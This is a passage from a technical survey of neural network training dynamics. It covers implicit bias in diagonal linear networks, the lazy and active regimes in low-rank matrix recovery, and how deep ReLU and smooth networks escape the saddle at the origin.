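As ε shrinks, the network approaches the ℓ1 solution much more slowly when the coordinates of the input are similar. With x = (0.9, 1) and y = 1, the ℓ1 solution is again (0, 1), but the same calculation gives β₁ ≈ ε^0.2. Reducing β₁ to 0.01 requires ε ≈ 10^(−10).

The term ln|β_i| in Q causes this delay. A vector with a single nonzero coefficient of 1 has the same ℓ2 norm as one with a hundred coefficients of 0.1. At ε = 0.001, the ratio of Q to the ℓ1 norm is about 12.8 for the first vector and 10.5 for the second, a difference of 22%. Reducing the difference to 10% requires ε ≈ 2 × 10^(−6), and reducing it to 1% requires about 10^(−51). Woodworth and colleagues proved that for Q to match the ℓ1 norm to a relative accuracy δ with n₀ inputs, ε must be below n₀^(−1/4 − 1/(8δ)). The ℓ2 limit is much easier to reach. If the smallest possible ℓ2 norm is 1, their bound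 guarantees a squared norm within 1% of the minimum once ε is about 20.

For networks of depth L > 2, where β_i = u_i^L − v_i^L, Woodworth and colleagues found the same two limits, but ε only has to shrink as a power of the accuracy. In the example with inputs 0.9 and 1, a network of depth 3 reaches β₁ = 0.01 at ε ≈ 0.027. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) similarly proves that learning coefficients one after another requires exponentially small initial weights in shallow models but only polynomially small ones in deeper models.

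Woodworth and colleagues also measured how ε affects test error. They drew standard Gaussian inputs and gave the target r nonzero coefficients of 1/√r each, with noise of variance 0.01. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to r·ln n₀ for the ℓ1 solution and to n₀ for the ℓ2 solution. With n₀ = 1,000 and r = 5, that is about 35 against 1,000, ignoring constants. For each number of examples, they found the largest ε that kept the test error at or below 0.025, compared with about 1 for predicting zero everywhere. Close to the minimum number of examples for the ℓ1 solution, ε had to be extremely small, but with slightly more examples it could be much larger. Since small weights also slow the escape from the saddle, they recommend the largest ε that still gives a low test error.

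### Width and imbalance

The exponent γ appears again if each input has w hidden neurons of its own, with random weights of variance σ² = w^(−γ). Woodworth and colleagues proved that if the initial outputs vanish as w grows, Q has the same form, with ε² replaced by the limit of σ²w/2 = w^(1−γ)/2. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) accordingly describes a width of w as equivalent to multiplying the initial scale by √w. As w grows, γ < 1 leads to the ℓ2 norm and γ > 1 to the ℓ1 norm, while at γ = 1 the penalty stays between the two at any width. For γ > 1, ln(1/ε²) grows only as (γ − 1) ln w, so even very wide networks can be far from the ℓ1 limit.

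If products of two weights replace the squares, imbalance between the layers also pushes training towards the kernel regime, as in the one-input network. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that in this case the sum of the squares of the two initial weights controls the regime. In an experiment with a sparse target, balanced initial weights gave the best predictions.

### The path between saddles

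The formula for β_i also describes the path, not just its end. To follow it as ε → 0, measure time in units of ½ ln(1/ε), and give each input a score q_i = 2s_i/ln(1/ε), which starts at zero and changes at the rate −g_i in the new time. Unless q_i is close to zero, the formula becomes

|β_i| ≈ ε^(2(1−|q_i|)).

If |q_i| is below 1, the coefficient goes to zero in the limit. If q_i is exactly 1 or −1, the coefficient can have any finite size with the same sign as q_i. The value of |q_i| cannot exceed 1, because the coefficient would then be infinite.

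These rules determine the whole limiting path through an algorithm:

1. Start with all coefficients and scores at zero.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed while each score moves at the constant rate −g_i, until a moving score reaches 1 or −1.
3. Minimise the loss again. Coefficients with score 1 may be positive or zero, those with score −1 may be negative or zero, and all others must be zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every g_i is zero.

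Between jumps, the network sits at a saddle where the coefficients in use fit the data as well as they can without the others. Pesme and Flammarion proved in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) that gradient flow converges to this path as ε → 0, uniformly over any bounded interval of rescaled time that stays away from the jumps. The loss falls at every jump, and if an exact fit exists, the path ends at the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Martin Burger and colleagues had already published the same algorithm in signal processing in 2013, as the adaptive inverse scale space method.

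An example by Pesme and Flammarion shows that coefficients can also disappear again. Over the training set, the two inputs have sums of squares of 1 and 0.1, the sum of their products is 0.2, and the exact fit is (−0.2, 2). (The paper prints −0.2 instead of 0.1, but the saddles it lists require 0.1.) The algorithm gives these stages:

| Rescaled time | β₁ | β₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
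| 5 to 6.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6.7 to 23.3 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.012 |
| After 23.3 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The scores first rise at rates of 0.2 and 0.16, so the first input becomes active at time 5. When the second score also reaches 1, training still cannot reach the exact fit, which needs a negative β₁, because the first score is positive. The first coefficient returns to zero, and its score takes 16.7 time units to fall from 1 to −1. A greedy method that added the second input and refitted both coefficients would have reached the exact fit at time 6.7. Pesme and Flammarion therefore reject the common belief that training always follows the direction of most negative curvature to the next saddle. The next saddle also depends on the scores, which depend on the whole path so far.

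If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the target's nonzero coefficients β_i differ enough in size, the network learns them one at a time, from largest to smallest. It learns β_i at a rescaled time close to 1/|β_i|, and no learned coefficient returns to zero.

### Assumptions and the step that fails for matrices

Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, had proved the first complete result of this kind under stronger assumptions. Every input must correlate positively with the target, and no two inputs may correlate positively with each other. These assumptions require at least as many examples as inputs, so the theorem does not cover the choice between exact fits. They also ensure that a coefficient stays active once it becomes active. The active coefficients at rescaled time τ are those that are nonzero when the loss plus (1/τ)Σβ_i is minimised over all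 β_i ≥ 0. This is a version of the Lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, with a penalty that weakens over time.

In Berthier's simulation with four inputs and five examples, the jumps were visibly sharper when the coefficients started at 10^(−20) instead of 10^(−8). The last coefficient to appear was the second largest and reduced the loss the most, so coefficients need not appear in order of their size or their effect on the loss.

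Pesme and Flammarion allow any number of examples and inputs. They assume only that the inputs are in general position, which rules out exact coincidences and holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution. Their proof is difficult mainly because the limiting path jumps while every actual path is continuous. To follow the curves between saddles, they measure progress along each path by time plus distance travelled, which keeps the speed at or below 1 for every ε. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in their experiments the approximation became worse after each saddle.

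The proof relies on the accumulated gradient s_i determining β_i. The gradient multiplies each weight by a number, and the order of these multiplications doesn't matter. In a network with full matrices, the gradients are matrices too, and the result generally depends on the order of multiplication. The accumulated gradient then no longer determines the weights, so the derivation of Q fails. Woodworth and colleagues could extend the formula to matrices only when the data matrices commute, meaning that their products don't depend on the order.

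The proof for full matrices stops at the second saddle because training might approach it in a direction from which the rank can never rise. Diagonal networks also avoid this problem, because u_i v_i = ε² throughout training and so no weight becomes exactly zero. The scores measure how close each inactive coefficient is to growing.

### Waiting and descent in high dimension

Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, used dynamical mean-field theory to study these networks on Gaussian data as the numbers of inputs and examples grow in proportion. For small ε, they found two phases. During the search phase, which lasts for a time of order one, the coefficients stay of order ε² and the loss hardly changes, but the coefficients' growth rates separate. In the descent phase, at times of order ln(1/ε), the coefficients become visible one after another. With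 unlimited data and their scaling of the weights, a target coefficient β_i appears at about 2 ln(1/ε)/|β_i|. For ε = 0.001, coefficients of 2 and 1 appear at times 6.9 and 13.8.

Small initial weights also slow the end of training. With fewer examples than inputs, the training loss eventually decays exponentially, at a rate that falls as ε shrinks. The equation for dβ_i/dt suggests that this happens because coefficients near zero contribute almost nothing to the kernel when ε is small, so the remaining errors decay more slowly. A smaller ε improves the final predictions for sparse targets but delays both the first drop in the loss and the final convergence.

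Nishiyama and Imaizumi proved their basic equations for a slightly modified network and derived the phases and rates by heuristic arguments. Simulations with 500 inputs agreed closely with the predictions. On gene-expression data with 200 inputs and 100 examples, the final test errors also matched the predictions, but the convergence rates followed only the predicted trend.

### Starting from pretrained weights

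Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, modelled fine-tuning with coefficients u_i v_i that start at pretrained values, some of which are nonzero. They held these starting values fixed and let the imbalance u_i² − v_i² go to zero. The pretrained weights need not be small, but training still leaves the kernel regime because the layers are balanced.

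Only the algorithm's starting point changes. Inherited coefficients start with a score of 1 or −1, according to their sign, and the others start with a score of zero. Gradient flow then minimises a modified ℓ1 norm. An inherited coefficient adds nothing to this norm if it keeps its sign, whatever its new size, and adds 2|β_i| if it changes sign. A new coefficient adds |β_i| as usual.

This saves examples when the pretrained model already uses the right inputs. Suppose the new task has k nonzero coefficients, m of which are missing from the pretrained model, and the coefficients it does inherit are all relevant and have the right signs. Without noise, exact recovery takes on the order of k + m·ln n₀ examples, instead of k·ln n₀ when starting from zero. For 10,000 inputs, k = 50 and m = 5, this is about 96 instead of 460, ignoring constants.

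With noisy targets, an exact fit would reproduce the noise, so training has to stop early. Declèves and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs, enough examples and large enough target coefficients, the limiting path finds all the missing coefficients and corrects wrong signs before it activates any new irrelevant input. Irrelevant inputs inherited from pretraining may remain when training stops.

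## Recovering a low-rank matrix with a two-layer linear network

In a diagonal network, each coefficient has its own training speed, which increases as the coefficient grows. Tu and colleagues found the same behaviour in two-layer linear networks with full weight matrices and random Gaussian initial weights, where the singular values of the learned matrix replace the coefficients. A single equation describes training for initial weights ranging from large to very small. They conclude that training is only ever lazy, active or a mixture of the two, which would mean that the mean-field regime is not a separate third kind.

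### One equation for the learned matrix

The network multiplies its input by A = W_2W_1 and has the loss C(A). With G for the gradient ∇C(A), gradient flow on the weights gives

dA/dt = −W_2W_2ᵀ G − G W_1ᵀW_1.

To follow A without following the weights, one needs W_2W_2ᵀ and W_1ᵀW_1 as functions of A. In the kernel regime, both stay close to their initial value, σ²w times the identity matrix I. With balanced weights, they equal √(AAᵀ) and √(AᵀA). Tu and colleagues proved that wide networks with random initial weights combine the two cases:

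dA/dt ≈ −√(AAᵀ + σ⁴w²I) G − G √(AᵀA + σ⁴w²I).

A special starting point shows where the square roots come from. Gradient flow conserves the matrix W_1W_1ᵀ − W_2ᵀW_2. Suppose that the network is exactly as wide as its input and that this matrix equals 2σ²w I. Multiplying by W_1ᵀ from the left and W_1 from the right gives

(W_1ᵀW_1)² = AᵀA + 2σ²w W_1ᵀW_1,

a quadratic equation with the solution W_1ᵀW_1 = √(AᵀA + σ⁴w²I) + σ²w I. In the same way, W_2W_2ᵀ = √(AAᵀ + σ⁴w²I) − σ²w I. The two extra terms cancel in dA/dt, so the equation is exact. An anonymous referee suggested this shortcut to Tu and colleagues. It does not cover random weights of equal variance, for which the conserved matrix has eigenvalues near both σ²w and −σ²w. The equations are then cubic, and the proof is much longer.

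For random weights, the proof requires the width w to be much larger than the number d of inputs and outputs. The error in W_1ᵀW_1 is at most of order √(d/w) times its largest eigenvalue, and also at most of order σ²w. This is accurate enough for the large singular values of A. But once some of them have grown, the error bound can be as large as the predicted speed of the small ones, so the theorem no longer determines that speed precisely.

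### A threshold for each singular value

Let s be a singular value of A with singular vectors u and v. The equation gives

ds/dt ≈ −2√(s² + σ⁴w²) uᵀGv.

While s is well below σ²w, the square root is almost constant and s trains as in the kernel regime. When s is well above σ²w, its speed is proportional to s. The one-input network has the same formula but only one singular value, whereas in a larger network some singular values can be lazy while others are active.

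The hidden layer also changes when a singular value crosses the threshold. The first layer maps v to W_1v, and the output along u depends on the hidden direction W_2ᵀu. These two vectors are almost orthogonal in the lazy case and almost parallel in the active one, as in the one-input network.

At the start, the singular values of A are of order σ²√(wd), a factor of √(w/d) below the threshold. If w is much larger than d, all of them are therefore lazy at first, however small σ² is.

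### Why a short lazy phase helps

A balanced network can get stuck at zero. If A has the same singular vectors as the target and the loss is half the squared error, each singular value obeys

ds/dt = 2|s|(s* − s),

where s* is the target's singular value. Measured along the target's singular vectors, s can start out negative. It then rises only to zero, where its speed vanishes. With random signs, a network learning five singular values would have a probability of only 1/32 of learning all of them. In the mixed equation, √(s² + σ⁴w²) replaces |s|, so the speed at s = 0 is 2σ²w s* and s passes through zero.

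The lazy phase also aligns the network with the target. While A is small, G hardly changes, so training adds a growing multiple of −G to the random initial matrix. For the squared loss, −G is proportional to the target. When the largest singular value of A reaches σ²w, the random part of A is smaller than the learned part by a factor of about √(w/d), and the leading singular vectors of A are close to those of the target. Training thus produces the alignment that earlier exact solutions had to assume. Tu and colleagues proved that, in their recovery task, the alignment lasts until the network has learned the low-rank matrix.

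Martin and colleagues also start with a conserved matrix that is a multiple of the identity, but their network is narrower than its input. The first layer therefore maps some input directions to zero, and the mixed equation does not hold exactly. The singular vectors of A must turn towards those of the target during training. In simulations with 500 inputs, 500 outputs and 375 neurons, this alignment took nearly the same time for all small initial scales.

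### The recovery task and its phase diagram

The task is to recover a d × d matrix A* of rank K from a noisy copy, A* + E. The nonzero singular values of A* are a_1 d ≥ … ≥ a_K d, where K and the a_i stay fixed as d grows. If the entries of E are independent standard Gaussians, the largest singular value of E is about 2√d. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the network's matrix A and A* + E, and the test error is the mean squared difference between A and A*.

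The width is w = d^p and the variance is σ² = d^q. Tu and colleagues require p > 1, so that the network is wider than the matrix. They also require 2q + p < 0, so that the random initial entries of A, which have variance σ⁴w = d^(2q+p), vanish as d grows. The threshold σ²w is d^(p+q) and the singular values of A* are of order d, so their Theorem 2 places the boundary at p + q = 1.

For p + q > 1, all singular values stay lazy. If the learning rate is far below d²/(σ²w), the test error stays above a positive constant throughout training, because lazy training fits the signal A* and the noise E at the same relative speed. If we ignore the small initial matrix, A = u(A* + E), where u rises from 0 to 1. When the entries of A* and E both have mean square 1, the test error is (1 − u)² + u², which never falls below 1/2.

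For p + q < 1, the K signal values cross the threshold and grow to full size before the network has fitted much of the noise. With a learning rate η far below d, the test error is close to zero after

(1/η) · [Δ/a_K + 2m/g + m/(2a_K)] · d ln d

steps, up to lower-order terms. Here Δ = 1 − p − q, m is the larger of 1 and 2Δ, and g is a constant that depends only on the a_i. The first term is the time the weakest signal value takes to grow from σ²w to half its final size. The second allows the alignment to improve, and the third allows the singular values to settle. The lazy phase before all this takes a time of order d/η, which is shorter by a factor of order ln d.

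At that step, the test error is at most of order

σ⁴w + (σ²w ln d/d)² + d^(−1/2) + σ²w/d + (η ln d/d)²,

and every term goes to zero as d grows. The guarantee applies only around this stopping time. If training continues, the network goes on to fit E, and the test error rises again.

### One pair of exponents on each side

The table compares an active and a lazy network for d = 500 and K = 5. The target is a sum of five products of random Gaussian vectors, scaled so that its entries have mean square 1. Its singular values are about 224, and the noise's reach about 45. Tu and colleagues simulated the active pair. The last two rows are estimates from the mixed equation with the usual learning rates, d²/(50·224) for the active network and d²/(50σ²w) for the lazy one.

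| | p = 2.25, q = −1.85 | p = 2.75, q = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p + q | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Width | 1.2 million | 26 million |
| Variance σ² | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
| Largest initial singular value of A | 0.5 | 21 |
| Threshold σ²w | 12 | 2,364 |
| Lowest test error | About 0.1 | About 0.55 |
| Steps to reach it | About 70 | About 10 |

Predicting zero everywhere gives a test error of 1, and so does fitting the noise completely. The active network reaches its lowest error when the signal values are about 90% learned. By then it has also fitted nearly 30% of the noise, which contributes about 0.08 to the error.

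In this example the largest noise values are above the threshold, so they too would eventually become active. The network still recovers the signal because the larger singular values grow sooner.

### Simulations with a rank-5 target

In the simulation of the active pair, the training and test errors of gradient descent nearly matched those from the mixed equation. The five largest singular values sped up as they crossed σ²w and converged before the others. The test error was lowest in the short interval after they converged and before the network fitted the noise.

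Tu and colleagues also trained networks with d = 200 for each pair (p, q) on a 35 × 35 grid, with p from 0 to 2.8 and q from −3 to 0. The lowest test error during training was small on the active side of the predicted boundary and large on the lazy side. They measured the rank of A as the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. At the step with the lowest test error, this measure was roughly correct for active networks and too high for lazy ones.

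The results also extend beyond the theorem. Networks narrower than d still recovered the matrix well, even at widths close to its rank, and the mixed equation stayed accurate over almost the whole grid. All runs used the same target and noise, so the map does not show how much the results vary between random draws.

### Target size and the width of lazy networks

In general, the boundary lies where σ²w equals the largest singular value of the target matrix. If A* has full rank and random entries of order one, that singular value is of order √d instead of d, so the boundary moves to p + q = 1/2. At d = 500 and σ²w = 100, the network would train mostly lazily on a random full-rank target with singular values up to 45, but actively on the rank-5 target.

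Tu and colleagues suggest that linear networks thus adapt to the task, using active training when there is low-rank structure and the faster lazy training when there is none. But the threshold depends on the target's size rather than its rank, so multiplying the full-rank target by ten would also make its training active.

The boundary also implies a minimum width for lazy training. In the lazy regime, p + q > 1 and 2q + p < 0. Since p = 2(p + q) − (2q + p), p must be above 2, so with a low-rank target the network needs more than about d² neurons, or 250,000 for d = 500. The lazy network in the table uses 26 billion weights to represent a matrix with 250,000 entries. For a full-rank target, p > 1 is enough.

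According to Tu and colleagues, this could explain why lazy training is rare in practice. Their argument assumes that only the choice of σ² keeps the random initial output small. Subtracting the initial output, as some lazy-training experiments on nonlinear networks do, removes the condition 2q + p < 0 and so the need for so many neurons.

### Is the mean-field regime a third regime?

If σ² = w^(−γ), then q = −γp, and the lazy condition p + q > 1 becomes (1 − γ)p > 1. At γ = 3/4, the network is lazy only if its width exceeds d⁴. At γ = 1, the threshold σ²w is 1 at every width, far below the signal values of order d, so the network is active and γ = 1 is not a critical scale for this task.

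It is critical when the target stays fixed as the width grows. A singular value of order one then spends much of training near the threshold, where its speed is neither constant nor proportional to its size. In the phase diagram, this case is the line p + q = 1, which Theorem 2 leaves out. Away from the line, the ratio of target to threshold grows or shrinks as a power of d, so on the active side, crossing the threshold takes only a small share of the training time.

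One equation covers all three cases, and in that sense the claim that there is no third regime is correct. But Jacot and colleagues distinguish regimes by what happens in the limit of infinite width, and for a fixed target the equation still gives their three cases. The disagreement is mainly about whether a boundary case counts as a regime.

The active regime also looks more uniform with two layers than it would with more. At L = 2, moving away from the boundary lengthens training only through the factor Δ in front of d ln d. For deeper networks, a rough estimate gives a threshold of (σ√w)^L, the inverse of the fraction by which the weights change in the kernel regime. Reaching this threshold takes a time of order (σ√w)^(−(L−2)), which is independent of the width at γ = 1 and grows as a power of the width for γ > 1. The initial lazy phase is then no longer short, and the later saddles are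 not strict. A year after the two-layer result, Bantzis and colleagues, including Jacot, still listed the mean-field and saddle-to-saddle regimes as distinct active regimes.

Active training does not always show separate plateaus. In the recovery task, the wait before a signal value rises lasts about Δ ln d times as long as the rise itself. This factor is only 3.7 for the active network in the table, so the rises of different signal values can overlap.

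Jacot and colleagues point out that for γ > 1, nothing happens within a fixed number of training steps as the width goes to infinity. With two layers, this is true of the loss but not of the features. The singular values cross σ²w in a time of order one, while they are still close to zero. A network can therefore be active by the criterion of Tu and colleagues while its loss is still on the first plateau.

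The threshold can move over long training because it comes from a conserved quantity that finite steps and noise can gradually reduce. Zhang and colleagues proved that random errors in the targets move a two-layer linear network out of the lazy regime. They report a similar transition with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat minima.

### Layers of unequal size

If the entries of W_1 and W_2 have variances σ_1² and σ_2², the threshold is w times their average, as in the one-input network, but the random initial matrix depends only on the product σ_1σ_2. Making the first-layer weights ten times larger and the second-layer weights ten times smaller therefore leaves the initial output unchanged but raises the threshold about fiftyfold. In the active network from the table, the threshold would rise from 12 to about 600, which is larger than every singular value of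 the target. Unequal layers can thus make a network lazy at widths below d², so the minimum width found above applies only to layers of equal variance.

Working at the same time as Tu and colleagues, Kunin and colleagues derived the mixed equation for a conserved matrix equal to δI, with |δ|/2 in place of σ²w. *From Lazy to Rich* solves this case exactly when the inputs are whitened and the width equals the smaller of the input and output dimensions. The solution gives the learned matrix and the NTK at every point in training.

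In narrow networks, it also matters which layer is larger. Kunin and colleagues study a single linear neuron with many inputs, input weights b and output weight a, and define δ = a² − |b|². If a is much larger than |b|, a small change in b can produce any linear function, and training is lazy. If |b| is much larger than a, training first changes a, which only rescales the output along the initial direction of b. The network quickly finds the best fit in that direction, then slowly rotates b. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime. With a target of length 1 and δ = −100, the first stage takes about 0.01 time units, but raising the cosine between b and the target from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 300.

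The same distinction applies to linear networks with several neurons. If the width is at least as large as both the number of inputs and the number of outputs, a strong imbalance in either direction leads to lazy training. If the width lies between these two numbers, a strong imbalance leads to lazy training in one direction and a delayed rich phase in the other. Fast feature learning in linear networks requires balanced layers.

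Kunin and colleagues found that an imbalance that makes a linear network lazy can speed up feature learning in a ReLU network. When the output weights are much larger than the input weights, small movements of the input weights can greatly change their directions, and so change which examples activate each neuron. The NTK then changes even though the weights have moved little. In experiments with 100 inputs and a target produced by a small ReLU network, the lowest test loss came from a small overall scale combined with larger output weights.

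## How deep nonlinear networks leave the saddle at zero

A deep linear network that starts from vanishing weights first leaves the origin along the path of a width-one network. In a nonlinear network, the first escape depends on how the activation φ behaves for small inputs. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with tiny weights behaves much like a linear one. The ReLU has a kink at zero that looks the same at every scale, so a ReLU network remains nonlinear however small its weights are.

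### Escape directions in ReLU networks

Bantzis and colleagues study deep ReLU networks without biases. Let G_k be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example k, evaluated where all outputs are zero. Near the origin, the loss differs from its value there by approximately

H(θ) = Σ_k G_k·f(x_k; θ).

In a linear network H is a polynomial, but here it has kinks that reach all the way to the origin. It still satisfies H(cθ) = c^L H(θ) for positive c, which is enough to separate the direction of the weights from their length. Writing θ = |θ|n, where n has length 1, gradient flow on H gives

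d|θ|/dt = −L|θ|^(L−1) H(n), dn/dt = −|θ|^(L−2) P∇H(n),

where P removes the part of the gradient that points along n. As in linear networks, n moves downhill on the unit sphere along a curve that does not depend on |θ|, so sufficiently small weights settle into a direction before they grow large enough for the approximation to fail.

An escape direction is a direction in which n stops moving while H is negative. Bantzis and colleagues represent it by a vector ρ with squared length L and define its speed s by ∇H(ρ) = −sρ. Since H(ρ) = −s, the fastest direction is the one with the lowest H. Weights that start at ερ keep the form cρ, with

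dc/dt = s·c^(L−1).

This is the growth equation of deep linear networks with s in place of the largest singular value, so the wait again grows as ln(1/ε) for L = 2 and as ε^(−(L−2)) for deeper networks. (The paper's formula for |θ| mixes two normalisations, which affects the constant but not the power of ε.)

### Why later layers are nearly rank one

The main theorem of Bantzis and colleagues shows that, in the fastest escape direction, later layers are close to both rank one and linear. In the weight matrix of layer ℓ, the share of the sum of squared singular values that does not come from the largest one is at most a constant times ℓ^(−1/2). This share is zero for a matrix of rank one. The same bound holds for this share in the matrix of the layer's outputs on the training set, and for the share of the layer's squared signal that the ReLU removes.

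In the proof, the norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because ρ has squared length L, the product of the norms of the L weight matrices is at most 1. A matrix of norm 1 can preserve the full size of its inputs only if these inputs, collected over all examples, form a matrix of rank one. Otherwise it loses part of the signal. The network cannot lose much signal in total along a fast escape direction, so only a limited number of layers can receive inputs far from rank one, however deep the network is. Once the signal is nearly rank one, escape is fastest if the remaining layers pass it on, so their weight matrices are nearly rank one as well.

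The constant in the bound depends on the speed s, and the theorem would be of little use if s fell with depth. Bantzis and colleagues prove that adding layers never lowers the highest possible speed. They keep only the neuron in the last hidden layer that contributes most relative to its weight, and give it the weight of all the others. They then insert layers that multiply this neuron's output by 1. The ReLU doesn't change a nonnegative output, and each new layer uses exactly the extra squared length that the greater depth allows. A deeper network still takes longer to escape from small weights, because the escape time depends on ε^(−(L−2)) as well as on s.

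### A first layer of rank two

In many simple examples, every layer of the first escape direction has rank exactly one. Bantzis and colleagues constructed an exception using a depth-3 network and eight equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with G alternating between 1 and −1.

If all three matrices have rank one, the network computes a multiple of a single ReLU neuron. The best such neuron is aligned with one of the eight points and outputs 1 there, 0.707 at the two neighbouring points and 0 elsewhere, which gives a speed of 2 × 0.707 − 1 = 0.414.

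Four neurons in the first layer do better. They respond to the right, left, up and down directions, each with an input weight of 1/2. A neuron in the second layer adds the right and left responses and subtracts the up and down responses, again with weights of 1/2. Its output is 1/4 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and zero at the other six points. With a last weight of −1, the speed is 1/2. (The paper prints this weight as 1, which would raise the loss.) The first weight matrix has two equal singular values, so it is not even approximately rank one.

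The example also shows how loose the theorem's bound is. With a speed of 1/2, the bound on the share of the smaller singular values is below 1, and therefore informative, only for networks with more than about 115,000 layers.

The theorem describes the fastest escape direction, but training may not find it. When Bantzis and colleagues minimised H on the sphere by gradient descent, wider networks more often found a direction with an escape speed above 0.414. However, finding the fastest direction is NP-hard even in shallow networks, so the required width may grow exponentially in the worst case.

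### Bottleneck rank

The second and third matrices in the example pass on only one number, although the first has rank two. Matrix rank does not capture this kind of simplicity, so Bantzis and colleagues use the bottleneck rank, which Jacot introduced in 2023. It is the smallest k for which the network's function can be written as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g outputs k numbers and both h and g are piecewise linear. They conjecture that deep ReLU networks move through saddles of increasing bottleneck rank, as linear networks do with matrix rank, and stop once the rank is high enough to fit the data.

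This conjecture is informative only for networks with several outputs. With a single output, g can be the whole network and h the identity, so the bottleneck rank never exceeds one. The two-layer ReLU network that fitted two data points in separate drops in the loss had a single output, so the bottleneck rank cannot distinguish its two stages.

Bantzis and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using a network with six weight matrices, 1,000 neurons per hidden layer and an initial standard deviation of 0.001, which corresponds to γ = 2. After the first escape, each matrix had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training. Experiments on small colour photographs also showed a stronger low-rank bias in later layers. The plateaus were less distinct at depth 4 than at depth 6, and Bantzis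 and colleagues suggest that clear saddle-to-saddle training in ReLU networks may require depth as well as small weights.

As in wide linear networks with γ = 2, these runs do not start close to the origin. The digit network has about 4.8 million weights, so its initial weight vector has length 2.2 even though each weight is tiny.

Extending the proof to the second saddle is harder for ReLU networks than for linear networks, where weights that are exactly balanced and rank one stay that way. In a ReLU network, gradient flow preserves only the difference between the squared lengths of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The layers are also only approximately rank one at the start, and nothing yet rules out that they move further from rank one before training reaches the next saddle.

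### Counting the small layers

For smooth activations, Rawal and DeWeese proved how long the first escape takes when only some layers start small. Their result covers activations with φ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero, including tanh and two smooth relatives of the ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The network has one output and follows gradient flow on the squared loss. The first r weight matrices start at scale ε and the others at order one. The time until the small layers reach a fixed small size is of order

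- 1/Γ for r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3,

where Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average product of target and input. Width, total depth and the choice of activation affect only the constants.

In a chain of single linear neurons, the law follows from the growth equation of deep linear networks with r in place of L. If the r small weights all equal u and κ is the product of the remaining weights, then, while the output is small,

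du/dt = κΓu^(r−1).

For r = 1 the growth rate does not depend on u, so there is no long wait. The wait grows only logarithmically in 1/ε for a network of depth 20 with two small layers, but in proportion to 1/ε² for a network of depth 4 in which every layer is small.

This calculation assumes that the small layers grow together and that the others hardly move. In linear and ReLU networks, gradient flow exactly preserves the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring matrices, which keeps small layers of equal size together. Smooth activations break this law because multiplying W_(ℓ+1) by a constant scales the output of φ, while multiplying W_ℓ scales its input. Rawal and DeWeese show that the squared norms drift apart at a rate proportional to an average involving

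zφ′(z) − φ(z),

where z is the input to a neuron. This expression is zero for linear and ReLU neurons. For tanh it is about −(2/3)z³, which at z = 0.1 is only 0.7% of φ(z). A matrix version of the identity also controls the directions in which the layers grow. Together they keep the drift small throughout the first escape, during which the layers that start at order one move only by an amount of the order of the final u².

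The theorem also requires the network's linear part to correlate positively with the target at initialization. At most half of Gaussian draws satisfy this, as with the condition H < 0 in deep linear networks.

### Several features leave together

The law does not apply when Γ is zero, as with the target x₁², which has no linear correlation with mean-zero Gaussian inputs. The network is almost linear near the origin, so at leading order it learns nothing from such a target. Any escape has to come from higher-order terms and takes a different amount of time.

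Rawal and DeWeese also consider targets that are sums of several nonlinear features, Σ_k β_k φ(v_k·x), where each v_k is a unit vector. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Γ is proportional to the length of Σ_k β_k v_k. For two features of equal strength, Γ is therefore 41% larger when they are at right angles than when they are 120 degrees apart, and the first escape is correspondingly faster. If the two features point in opposite directions, they cancel and Γ is zero.

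All the features leave the first saddle together. Near the origin, the gradient of the first matrix points almost entirely along the single vector E[yx]. The parts of W_1 in other directions keep their initial size of order ε and become negligible as the part along E[yx] grows. For three orthogonal features with strengths 3, 2 and 1, the network's correlations with the features grow together in the ratio 3:2:1. In a linear network with three outputs, by contrast, singular values of 3, 2 and 1 emerge one after another, because the correlation between inputs and outputs is then a matrix with three separate directions.

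Growth along E[yx] does not necessarily give the best linear prediction. In the silent-alignment example with input variances 1 and 4, the network first learns the direction (1, 4), and the best prediction in that direction removes 89% of the loss. The network has to remove the rest of the loss, and learn the nonlinear parts of the features, later. The theorem leaves open whether this later learning involves further plateaus.

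In simulations with r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese estimated the constant for each r at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales. The predictions closely matched the simulations. For r = 4, the constant rose by less than 10% as ε increased from 12% to 60% of the escape threshold, and tanh, GELU and SiLU gave almost identical results. Predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, compared with 38% to 49% for three measures that ignored the angles between features. The law also held for images of digits and small photographs, including when the targets were class labels. For each r, a constant estimated from one digit experiment correctly predicted the escape times on photographs. Stochastic gradient descent gave similar results.

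### Effective units and invariant manifolds

Describing what happens after the first escape requires explaining why a wide network continues to behave like a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues, whose embedding theorem accounts for the intermediate saddles of linear networks, explain this with invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave once it is on them.

They describe a layer as a sum of units, each with its own input and output weights. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a neuron. In a convolutional layer, it is a kernel, a small filter that the network applies at every position of an image. In the attention layers of a transformer, it is a head, which combines information from different positions of the input. Gradient flow preserves four relations between units:

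- Two identical units stay identical.
- A unit with all its weights at zero stays there, provided that zero input weights give zero output.
- Two units with proportional weights stay proportional if a unit's output scales with its input weights, as in ReLU layers.
- Any linear dependence between units persists if their outputs are linear in the input weights.

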